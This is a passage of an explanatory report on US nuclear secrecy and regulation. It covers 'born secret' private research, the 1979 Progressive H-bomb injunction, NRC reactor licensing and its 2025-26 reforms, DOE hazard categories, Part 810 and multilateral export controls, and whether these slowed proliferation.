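Patterson warned in 1946 that existing law did not cover private discoveries, so the bar association slightly overstated its case when it said the hearings were silent about private data. His warning is the AEC's best evidence that Congress wanted to close the gap. But he was describing the Espionage Act, not the new definition, and Congress did not adopt Clark's clarifying words when it had the chance. Hewlett shows that Congress leaned strongly towards tight control, but not that it chose to control people with no connection to the government. The AEC repeatedly revised Part 26, set it aside in 1969 and never issued it.

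### Three private technologies

In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges for enriching uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) feared that the method might make weapon material cheaply in small plants that were easy to hide. But private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, and American firms would have fallen behind if the AEC had refused. The AEC therefore offered the companies access permits. A company could see the government's classified centrifuge data if it shared its own technical data and licensed its inventions to the government in return for royalties.

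The AEC's staff noticed that a company could escape these terms by declining to use government data. In April 1961 the AEC therefore extended the terms to all private centrifuge work, whether or not a company wanted government data. The extension implied that the companies' own results would be Restricted Data.

By 1964 the AEC's contractors were far ahead of the private companies. Its staff proposed ending the companies' access to government data, though the companies could have continued their research without it. Later in the decade the AEC asked four companies with permits to stop their centrifuge research, and Quist records that they complied. No court had decided whether the AEC could have forced them to stop.

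In 1957 the United States and Britain announced that they were declassifying research on controlled fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan research company, consulted the AEC about a newer approach, which was to heat pellets of fusion fuel with powerful, very short laser pulses until the fuel reacted. KMS was interested in controlled fusion, but the AEC saw possible uses in designing thermonuclear weapons, which also rely on fusion. The AEC therefore considered the information KMS was producing to be born secret.

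Part 26 would have covered this case, but the AEC had set it aside. The agency returned to its 1950s practice of negotiating no-cost contracts, which gave it a legal basis for controlling who received the results. A company with such a contract could continue research at its own expense but could not freely publish or sell what it learned. During the debate over Part 26, the AEC's general counsel had called requiring private people to sign contracts "very unorthodox" and warned that negotiating separate terms with each company could lead to unequal treatment. But if a company was willing to sign, a contract let the AEC avoid asking a court whether its authority extended to private research.

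An internal DOE review begun in 1990 recommended removing privately generated information from the Restricted Data category altogether. Instead, the DOE made it harder to put private work in the category. Its 1998 regulations required the secretary or deputy secretary of energy to decide each case personally and in writing. The energy secretary first declared private work Restricted Data under these rules on 26 June 2001. The decision covered certain information about SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a uranium enrichment method developed by the Australian company Silex Systems.

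This requirement adds a decision that the Act does not mention. In theory the SILEX information had been secret since its creation, but in practice an official had to declare it secret. The developers could still continue their work, but only with people cleared to see the classified parts, because the Act allows private people to produce Restricted Data but not to share it without authorisation. The declaration also left open whether anyone should use the process commercially. The Federation of American Scientists and other arms-control advocates argued that SILEX posed distinctive proliferation risks that weighed against adopting it.

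## Can the government stop a private citizen from publishing nuclear secrets?

The US government has done it once, for about six months. In March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, not to publish parts of an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He wrote that he knew of no earlier order like it in American history (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979). In September a local newspaper printed much the same information, and the government dropped its case before an appeals court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

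### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before publication. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought press freedom meant having no such bans. He accepted that the state could punish a harmful publication afterwards, but thought nobody should need a licenser's approval to print. American courts now limit punishment after publication as well. They are still more suspicious of prior restraints and presume them unconstitutional, so the government has to justify each one.

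The Supreme Court described an exception in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). It struck down a state law that allowed permanent injunctions against "malicious, scandalous, and defamatory" newspapers, but added that nobody would question a government's power, in wartime, to stop the publication of troopships' sailing dates or soldiers' locations. The House Committee on Government Operations, which examined the *Progressive* case in 1980, called this exception "ill-defined".

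In 1971 the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Supreme Court refused. The majority justices wrote separate opinions, and the test that mattered most in 1979 came from Potter Stewart's, which Byron White joined. Stewart would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the nation or its people. White also noted that Congress had not authorised such a ban, which left open whether a statute would change the answer.

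Officials in that litigation were sometimes wrong about what was still secret. Their worst example of possible harm was a decoded enemy message, which they said would reveal that Americans could intercept and read such messages. A *Post* reporter recognised the text and found it in a published volume of Senate hearings. The government had released the message itself to support its account of an attack in the Gulf of Tonkin. The House committee took this story from the journalist Ben Bagdikian, who described it in 1979.

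### The Atomic Energy Act's two clauses

The Atomic Energy Act gave the government the statute it had lacked in 1971. It lets the attorney general seek an injunction as soon as the responsible agency judges that someone is about to violate the Act. It also punishes anyone who discloses Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use the data for either purpose. In 1980, disclosure with only "reason to believe" could bring ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

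An editor who wants to inform American voters has no intent to injure the country, so a case against the press depends on the Act's "reason to believe" clause and on whether that clause covers publishing. The Act forbids people to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data, but does not mention publication. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, every earlier reported case under the clause involved espionage. Two legal scholars, Edgar and Schmidt, had searched the Act's legislative history and found nothing to show whether Congress had the press in mind.

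### Phillips's bomb design

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He called himself a below-average physics student and argued that if he could do it, almost any intelligent person could, so the government should guard plutonium more closely.

The claim that the government classified Phillips's paper is plausible but unconfirmed. TIME repeated it in a later retelling, and Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* states it as fact but cites no classification order or official statement. Strasser's *National Insecurity*, a January 1980 *Harvard Crimson* article written closer to the events, supports a different part of the story. It reports that Pakistani diplomatic officials asked Phillips for a copy in 1977 and that he told the Central Intelligence Agency. In TIME's version, Pakistani agents tried to kidnap him.

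It would also have been odd under the Atomic Energy Act, since any Restricted Data in the paper was already secret.

### Morland's article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer who specialised in energy and nuclear weapons, wrote an article for *The Progressive* called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". He interviewed scientists and DOE employees, Zhang and Henderson write, and combined what he learned with published material. The government did not claim that he had seen classified documents or that anyone had stolen them. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy was oppressive and did not work.

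On 27 February 1979 the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the DOE a copy of the article and asked it to check the technical details. Two senior officials found that a significant part was Restricted Data. On 2 March the DOE offered to help rewrite those passages so the rest could be published. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish the article unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued the next day, and Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March. If Day had not sent in the article, officials might not have seen it until it was published.

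### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The government argued that much of the article had never been public. It also claimed, more broadly, that it could censor facts "originating in the public domain" if someone had combined them in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

This argument has some merit, because public writing on a secret subject mixes correct statements with wrong guesses, and a foreign weapons designer may not know which are which. A writer who selects the correct statements and shows how they fit together adds something the separate sources lack. Warren accepted that this took skill and gave the example of G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

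In reply, the magazine cited *United States v. Heine*, a wartime espionage case. Heine had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, compiled from magazines, catalogues, correspondence and conversations. The appeals court noted that all of it came from sources "lawfully accessible to anyone" willing to find and collate it. The magazine argued that such information could justify neither a prosecution nor a ban.

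Warren did not have to choose between these positions, because he found that some of the article's central concepts were not public. He relied partly on Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, who swore that the public literature did not reveal them. Warren rejected the magazine's argument that Morland's information was publicly available, although Zhang and Henderson describe it that way. The case is weak authority for the broader claim, because a judge who believed that every fact in the article was already in print would have faced a harder question.

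### The injunction and the judge's doubts

Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide. Building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. He conceded that other countries might eventually succeed, but only five countries had one 26 years after the first American explosion.

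He decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would infringe its rights, but a later court could correct him. Wrongly allowing publication could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. He compared the article to reports of troop movements in wartime, which brought it within the *Near* exception. He saw no reason why voters needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. This did not fully answer Knoll, whose point was that outsiders could find the details.

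Warren considered the Pentagon Papers different because they were historical and threatened little more than embarrassment. He gave most weight to the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically prohibited the disclosure, but concluded that he could have issued the injunction without the Act because the government had also met Stewart's test.

That last conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of Warren's opinion. Stewart required harm that would surely and immediately follow, but Warren wrote in his discussion only that the article "could possibly" speed up a foreign programme. In his formal findings two days later, he wrote that publication "will result in" direct and immediate damage. The disparity of risk does not resolve this inconsistency, because it is a comparison of how bad the two mistakes would be and is little evidence of how likely either was. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer for the press,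 told Congress that the government should have to prove Stewart's kind of harm, and that the material's restricted status was no substitute for that proof.

Judge Warren dealt only briefly with the editors' state of mind. Knoll had said he was "totally convinced" that publication would benefit the United States. As Zhang and Henderson read the opinion, Warren treated "reason to believe" as established once he had found the information harmful. The DOE had told the editors that it was harmful before they decided to publish, which may have made the finding easier. If a warning from officials is enough to establish "reason to believe", the requirement protects very few writers who have been in contact with officials.

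Warren was openly reluctant to issue the injunction. He cited the adage that "bad cases make bad law" and said that wise and patriotic experts had reached opposite conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the parties to settle out of court, and warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, could produce similar conflicts. So on 26 March Warren offered the parties a panel of five mediators: two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. He gave them until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. They reached no agreement, and he issued the injunction that day.

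### Secret reports on open shelves

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the order on the grounds that the secret was already public. Officials had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports, which were then on open shelves at the Los Alamos Scientific Library for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed what the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

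Warren refused, following *Knopf v. Colby*, a 1975 appeals ruling that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure. He held that a mistaken release did not count. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read the reports. Under this approach, information can be available to any library visitor and still be legally secret. But the harm he wanted to prevent depended on what foreign governments knew, and the injunction could not keep the information from a government that had already copied the reports.

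The magazine also cited newspaper, magazine and encyclopedia articles, some of them prompted by the case. Warren found them too vague and speculative to matter. *Knopf* supports discounting such articles, since readers tend to doubt an outsider's guess but believe an official who confirms it. But Morland was also an outsider, and by suing to stop him, the government confirmed to foreign intelligence services that his account was substantially right.

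### Publication elsewhere

The magazine asked for a fast appeal, but on 2 July the Supreme Court refused, with two justices dissenting, because the magazine had forfeited any right to one by delaying its own filings. The court of appeals heard argument on 13 September, but by then the information was spreading.

On 27 August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent a letter on hydrogen bomb design to three members of Congress and several newspapers. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, it contained substantially the same Restricted Data as Morland's article. The DOE tried to warn each recipient. On 15 September a judge in California temporarily barred *The Daily Californian*, a student-oriented newspaper in Berkeley, from printing it. *The Madison Press Connection* in Wisconsin, which was not known to have received the letter, heard about the order and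 printed the letter the next day.

On 17 September the Justice Department announced that it would stop trying to prevent publication but would investigate possible crimes. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit closed the appeal on 1 October with a one-word ruling, "dismissed" (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

Under a settlement in September 1980, the government agreed not to prosecute anyone, and about 95 percent of the secret court papers became public. Warren refused to erase his orders from the record. The defendants had to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000.

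### Two readings of the outcome

The DOE told Congress in June 1980 that a third party had thwarted its efforts by publishing, but that it had still obtained "court enforcement" of the Act against both publications. The government had obtained the temporary order against *The Progressive* in one day. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later classification decisions. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they do not have to follow a trial court's ruling.

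Critics of secrecy can cite the same events as proof that an injunction fails once several people can work out the secret. A court can restrain only the people it knows about, and the *Press Connection* was not a party before either judge. But the evidence for independent discovery is less clear than it seems. Hansen wrote five months after the lawsuit had made the subject national news, so he knew there was something to find. Flerov had to infer from missing papers that a secret existed, whereas Hansen wrote after the government had announced one in open court.

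Both readings fit the facts. The government quickly stopped a publisher that had identified itself, and it kept the article out of print for six months. It could not keep the information from spreading, so it only gained time. Warren thought delay might matter a great deal with weapons of mass destruction, but nothing in the case shows whether this delay slowed any country's work on them.

### What remains undecided

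No appellate court decided in the lawsuit whether the Atomic Energy Act covers information that private people develop without government help. The House Committee on Government Operations pointed out that Warren never directly addressed the "born classified" idea, although he assumed in his order that Morland's own work could be Restricted Data. Higher courts also didn't decide whether the Act lets the government meet a lower standard than Stewart's, or whether a compilation of entirely public facts can be secret.

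If the government instead prosecuted someone after publication, the defendant could not rely on the presumption against prior restraint, and the government would not need to act before the material came out. But it would have to prove "reason to believe" to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, which is much harder than persuading one judge at a preliminary hearing. The *Progressive* case never tested whether the government could do this, because it agreed not to prosecute.

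## How are reactors and nuclear exports reviewed before they go ahead?

By 1959 the US government had declassified its information on civilian nuclear power, but a company still needed permission to build a reactor. Licensing officials judge a specific plant, including its site and operator, and export officials judge a specific transfer and its recipient.

### Licensing a reactor

Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) original licensing procedure, a company gets a construction permit, builds the plant and applies separately for an operating licence. Companies used this procedure for 98 percent of the nuclear plants now operating in the United States, according to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*.

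The company has to write the safety case itself. Its safety analysis report describes the reactor and the site, works through hypothetical accidents and explains which features would prevent them or limit the damage. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* sets out what happens next:

1. NRC staff check that the application contains enough information to review. If it does, they hold a public meeting near the site.
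2. They examine the design, the site's geology and surrounding population, the plant's likely response to accidents, the company's technical qualifications and the emergency plans. They publish their conclusions in a safety evaluation report and assess the environmental effects separately.
3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, makes its own review and reports to the NRC's five commissioners.
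4. The NRC holds a hearing, which the Atomic Energy Act requires before it can issue a construction permit.

The company finishes the design while it builds. To get the operating licence, it submits a final safety analysis report that also covers operating and emergency procedures, and it proposes technical specifications, the limits within which it must run the reactor. The staff and the advisory committee review the plant again. The NRC holds a second hearing only if someone whose interests may be affected asks for one.

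A company could therefore spend heavily on construction and then fail to get permission to operate. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says concern about this risk led the NRC to introduce the combined licence in 1989. This single licence covers construction and, on certain conditions, operation. It lists the inspections and tests the company must carry out and the criteria for passing them, and the NRC allows operation only after verifying that the criteria have been met. Opponents can get a hearing at that stage only by showing that the company has not met the criteria or will not meet them. Most of the argument takes place before construction, when changing the design is still cheap.

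Companies can settle some questions even earlier. An early site permit approves a location for 10 to 20 years without specifying a reactor, and a design certification approves a standard design for 15 years. A later applicant can rely on both without reopening the issues they resolved.

### Public hearings

People whom a plant might affect can ask to become parties to the case and challenge the application. A board of one lawyer and two technical experts hears their objections, which the NRC calls contentions. The Atomic Energy Act also requires a hearing on certain applications even if nobody objects. The commissioners used to hold this mandatory hearing near the end of a review, without public participation, to check their staff's work, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). The Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking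 Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* estimates that the hearing for a combined licence took three to four person-years of staff effort.

In June 2026 the NRC moved the mandatory hearing to an early stage of the review and changed its purpose to informing the public. The NRC argues that this lets the public see more of the process. But a hearing held before the staff finish their review cannot test their conclusions. Morgan Lewis reports that the commissioners no longer think a formal confirmation is necessary.

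### Inspectors and the power to shut a plant

The NRC keeps inspecting a plant after licensing it. At least two resident inspectors work at each nuclear power plant, and the agency has about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. According to the NRC, they visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees about safety concerns. They usually live near the plant, so the agency has rules to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect. An inspector can stay at one plant for no more than seven years and must disclose existing relationships with its staff. The agency also discourages inspectors from joining the staff's social activities.

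If inspectors find a serious problem, the NRC can order changes, or suspend or revoke the licence. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years. Shutdown orders are rare, partly because the technical specifications already require the licensee to shut the reactor down when certain safety equipment fails.

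The amount of inspection is now in dispute. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, reported for CNN that the NRC was proposing to cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent and have companies do more of the checking themselves. Officials said the cuts would not affect resident inspectors. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found problems, some of them significant, that the plants had missed. By May the Commission had revised its inspection programme, and an opening statement at the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026) praised the expected savings. It is too early to know whether the change has affected safety.

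### Why Congress split the AEC

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the AEC responsible for both encouraging a nuclear industry and regulating its safety. A strict safety decision could delay the plants the agency was trying to promote. This conflict became public in the early 1970s, when the AEC held long hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor's fuel after an accident. Some of the agency's experts testified that they doubted its standards were adequate.

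Congress abolished the AEC with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The NRC, which opened in January 1975, took over licensing and safety regulation but not the AEC's job of promoting the nuclear industry. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which DOE absorbed in 1977, took over research, the development of nuclear power and the weapons programme.

In 2007, an NRC task force recommended that the agency ask Congress to abolish the mandatory hearing. According to the Breakthrough Institute, one of the task force's reasons was that the split had left the NRC without the AEC's duty to promote nuclear energy. On that reasoning, the hearing had guarded against a conflict of interest that no longer existed.

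Critics now say the conflict is returning. In *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order of 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. Congress had already said in a 2024 law that regulation should not unnecessarily limit those benefits. Energy Department officials also sit on the NRC board carrying out the order, according to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*.

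The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September 2026 that Trump's nuclear orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly by requiring it to submit rule changes to the White House. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejected this, saying "We make and we own our regulatory decisions" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). Commissioners still make the licensing decisions, but the order weakens a protection that the 1974 Act was meant to build into the structure of government, so the public would not have to rely on a chairman's assurance about safety.

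### Deadlines since 2025

Trump's order blames the NRC for the decline of reactor construction. It counts 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, and only two authorised since then that have entered commercial operation. It also points out that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, and claims that slow reviews bring in more fees. The order therefore told the NRC to set these limits:

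- 18 months for a final decision on building and operating a new reactor;
- one year for a decision on continuing to operate an existing one;
- a fixed cap on the hourly fees it can recover, to enforce the deadlines.

Only a failure by the applicant can pause the review deadline. The NRC adopted fee caps in its 2026 fee rule, according to Congress's audit office (GAO 2026). The order also gave the agency until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations, but Nieh told Reuters in September that the work would continue well into 2027.

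Reviews have become faster, but the available figures cover different kinds of approval:

| Project | What the applicant sought | Length of review |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | Combined licence | Nearly four years |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | Construction permit | 14 months |
| Long Mott, Texas | Construction permit | More than 19 months from submission |
| Enrichment and other fuel plants before the order | Licence | Typically 18 to 20 months |
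| Orano enrichment plant, Tennessee | Licence to build and operate | About 13 months from acceptance, as now estimated |

The Vogtle figure comes from Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the reforms, and the Clinch River figure comes from the NRC (2026). Comparing them overstates the improvement, because Vogtle's combined licence covered both construction and operation, whereas the owners of Clinch River and Long Mott still need operating licences. Nieh said the NRC had met its 18-month schedule at Long Mott, but the company received its permit in November 2026, about 20 months after it applied in March 2025, so the schedule must have started after submission.

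A permit also does not mean that anyone will build. The chemical company Dow, which owns the Long Mott project, has not decided whether to go ahead, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). After 2007 the NRC hired staff for an expected wave of at least 20 applications, and most of those came to nothing. The order's figures show that reactor construction collapsed, but not how much of the collapse the regulator caused.

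Orano's application shows how a fast review can be delayed. The NRC planned to finish by April 2027, partly because the company's enrichment plant was supposed to resemble one the agency had already reviewed. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026) reports that reviewers found fewer similarities than expected and raised questions about the structural design. Orano answered about half of the reviewers' requests and asked for more time. The NRC moved its estimate to June, and Orano said this would not delay the start of enrichment in 2031.

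The NRC has also changed how it handles objections. Contested hearings often took years and usually did not start until the staff had finished their technical review. In cases opened on or after 3 December 2026, hearings must start as soon as practicable after a board accepts an objection. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC expects most hearings to take roughly 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest less than six months. The requirements for who may object did not change, but opponents may now have to argue their case before the staff have finished their analysis.

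Another rule would limit the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to reviews required by law and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. Licence renewals would no longer go to the committee automatically. The rule would take effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive first, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to GAO figures that Freedom Bunker cites. Most of the people GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or delays, but GAO thought it too soon to assess the agency's new efficiency measures. One commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told Congress that the NRC had lost its most experienced people. Nieh says the agency will spend more than 18 months reviewing an application if safety requires it.

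### DOE hazard categories

The 1974 split did not give the NRC general authority over the government's own weapons plants and laboratories. DOE owns most of them, pays contractors to run them and regulates their nuclear safety. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can recommend changes at these facilities but cannot order them.

DOE assigns each nuclear facility a hazard category according to the harm an accident could do, whatever the facility is for.

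| Category | Possible consequences of an accident | What places a facility there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significant harm beyond the site boundary | Usually a reactor producing more than 20 megawatts of heat |
| 2 | Significant harm on the site, beyond the immediate area | Larger amounts of radioactive material, or enough fissile material for an accidental chain reaction |
| 3 | Significant harm only close to the release | Smaller amounts that still exceed a set threshold |
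| Below 3 | Less than the category 3 level | Amounts under the threshold |

Operators begin by comparing the amount of each radioactive substance in the building with a table of thresholds. Under a 1992 DOE standard, since revised, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a facility in category 3 and 900 grams put it in category 2. They then consider how the material could escape, which depends on its form, its location and what might scatter it. A powder spreads more easily than a solid block of metal. Operators cannot lower the category just because the building has filters or alarms, since those might fail.

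For facilities in categories 1, 2 and 3, the contractor must write a safety analysis and propose operating limits, and DOE must approve both before work begins. The contractor must also check whether later changes fall within the approved analysis and go back to DOE with any that do not. A category 1 reactor needs a much deeper analysis than a small category 3 laboratory. Facilities below category 3 do not need this analysis, but DOE's radiation protection rules for workers still apply.

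The scheme matches scrutiny to the possible harm, which works because operators can weigh plutonium. But the department that wants the work done also approves its safety, so the AEC's old problem remains.

In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactor licences reuse test data and analysis from DOE and military reactor projects. The Union of Concerned Scientists and other opponents feared the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, especially if some of the data were classified. The NRC replied that it would still make its own safety evaluation, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

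### Exporting know-how under Part 810

The Atomic Energy Act bans anyone from helping, "directly or indirectly", to produce plutonium or enriched uranium outside the United States without authorisation. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2011) sets out two ways to get authorisation, either through a nuclear cooperation agreement between governments that specifically allows the work or from the energy secretary. The ban covers ordinary nuclear power stations as well as enrichment plants, because reactors produce plutonium as they run.

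DOE grants permission under a regulation called Part 810. The regulation covers unclassified technology and assistance, including advice and training, so an engineer may need approval to share something that is not secret. Published information and the results of basic research are exempt.

A *general authorisation* is permission that the regulation gives in advance. It lets an American company share most power-reactor technology with an approved country without applying, though the company may have to report the work. In 2015 DOE replaced its list of countries that needed special permission with a list of approved countries, as Steptoe's *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule on Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy* explains. As a result, a country that DOE has never considered now needs special permission until DOE adds it to the list.

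A *specific authorisation* is a decision on a particular application. Companies need one to share reactor technology with an unlisted country. They also need one for the most sensitive work in any country, including enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel, producing heavy water and making plutonium fuel.

Applications go to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that runs the weapons programme. The energy secretary can approve one only with the State Department's agreement and after consulting the NRC and the Commerce and Defense departments, according to eCFR's *Grant of specific authorization*. The test is whether the activity would be "inimical to the interest of the United States". Officials consider, among other things, whether the receiving country has accepted international inspections and whether it could get the same help elsewhere. Applicants have commonly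 waited many months, and some have waited more than a year. Much of the delay can come from the receiving government, which must give written assurances to use the technology peacefully.

Part 810 also applies inside the United States. If an engineer in Ohio explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, the law treats the conversation as an export to the colleague's country, known as a deemed export. A French colleague could normally receive power-reactor technology under a general authorisation because France is a listed country, but sharing the same technology with a Pakistani colleague would usually require specific authorisation. Sharing enrichment technology with either colleague would require specific authorisation. The rule does not count US permanent residents as foreign nationals.

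A company must therefore know its employees' nationalities as well as where its documents go. Officials can inspect goods at a port but have no similar way to check conversations, and they depend heavily on companies to recognise what is controlled and apply for permission.

### The suppliers' two lists

American controls have little effect if a buyer can get the same equipment from another country. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. The main exporting countries began meeting in London the following year, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and published common export guidelines in 1978.

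The group's trigger list covers nuclear material and equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as reactors, centrifuges and reprocessing plants. For any export on the list, the buyer's government must promise not to use it for a nuclear explosive and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Iraq had bought many ordinary industrial goods that were not on the trigger list, including machine tools and electronic equipment. In 1992 the suppliers added a dual-use list for goods with legitimate uses outside the nuclear industry that could also help make fissile material or a bomb. It includes certain vacuum pumps, strong alloys and frequency changers, which can control the speed of a centrifuge motor.

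Exporters of dual-use goods have to consider the buyer more than the object, because the same vacuum pump could go to a food factory or an enrichment plant. Officials ask who will use it, where and for what, and look for signs that the stated purpose is false. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also tell one another when they refuse a sale, so that the buyer can't take the same order to another member.

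The group decides by consensus, and each government enforces the guidelines through its own law. It is not a treaty organisation and cannot punish a member. In 1992 members agreed that most buyers of trigger-list items must accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. In 2008 they exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, from that condition. India could then buy civilian nuclear technology without giving up its weapons.

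The United States divides export review among three agencies. The NRC licenses exports of nuclear material and specialised nuclear equipment, the Commerce Department handles most dual-use goods, and DOE reviews nuclear know-how under Part 810.

### An engineer with an offer from abroad

Suppose an American engineer at an enrichment company receives an offer to advise on a new centrifuge plant in a friendly country. The plant will make fuel for power stations. She would have to deal with several separate controls:

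1. She first has to establish whether her advice would include Restricted Data. Much of American centrifuge design is still classified, and a Part 810 authorisation does not allow her to share it. That would require an agreement between the two governments, which she cannot obtain by herself, so she must either leave the classified material out or decline the job.
2. For unclassified advice, she needs a specific authorisation from the energy secretary. It makes no difference that the country is an ally or that she would give all her advice by video call from home. She would describe the work and the recipient, then wait for the agencies' review and the foreign government's assurances.
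3. If her client wants American centrifuge parts, the exporter needs an NRC licence. A high-performance vacuum pump or frequency changer may need a Commerce Department licence instead. Her own authorisation to give advice covers neither.
4. If she hires an assistant in the United States who is a foreign national, she needs permission to share the technology with that person too.
5. The client needs whatever construction and operating approvals its own country requires, and the plant will probably need IAEA inspections. Those are the client's responsibility, but their absence could lead American officials to refuse her application.

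DOE can attach conditions to its approval and require her to report on the work. If her role later expands from fuel supply to centrifuge design, she must check whether the original authorisation covers the new work.

Prosecutors enforce the rule against people who give advice. In 2017 a federal court sentenced Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, an American nuclear engineer, to two years in prison for recruiting experts in the United States to help a Chinese state-owned nuclear company without DOE's permission. Prosecutors did not have to show that any of the information was classified, because the offence was giving the help without authorisation.

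A foreign engineer working abroad without American technology would generally not need these American permissions. Other governments would have to control his work, which is why the supplier countries' common lists matter. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, for example, built a smuggling network that relied largely on suppliers outside the United States.

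## Did secrecy and review slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and what did they cost?

The case for copying nuclear controls rests largely on the fact that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. He drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who thought that China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel might all acquire them within ten years. Most forecasters of the time considered the spread inevitable, according to an essay in Asterisk. Four of the eight countries on McNamara's list eventually built bombs, including South Africa, which later dismantled its six.

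### Nine countries, several explanations

While governments wrote the licensing and export rules, they also did other things that could have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies that gave up the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed the nuclear ambitions of its own allies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The United Nations authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Most governments also came to believe that a respectable country does not have nuclear weapons.

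Export controls and U.S. security promises often reached the same countries at the same time. After India's 1974 test, exporters tightened their rules while Washington renewed its promises to allies. If an ally then dropped its nuclear plans, the timing alone can't show which of the two was the reason. A country that never wanted a bomb would not have built one even if it had the blueprints.

Countries that could have built nuclear weapons but did not are more informative. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuge technology independently but did not go on to build weapons, according to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, thinks the lack of a clear motive did much to keep Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany from going beyond early exploration, though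 he concedes that motives are hard to study. The Asterisk essay goes further and argues that the vast majority of countries weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. Export controls may have raised those costs. But the best evidence of whether secrecy stopped anyone comes from people who were actually trying to design or build a weapon.

### The Nth Country Experiment

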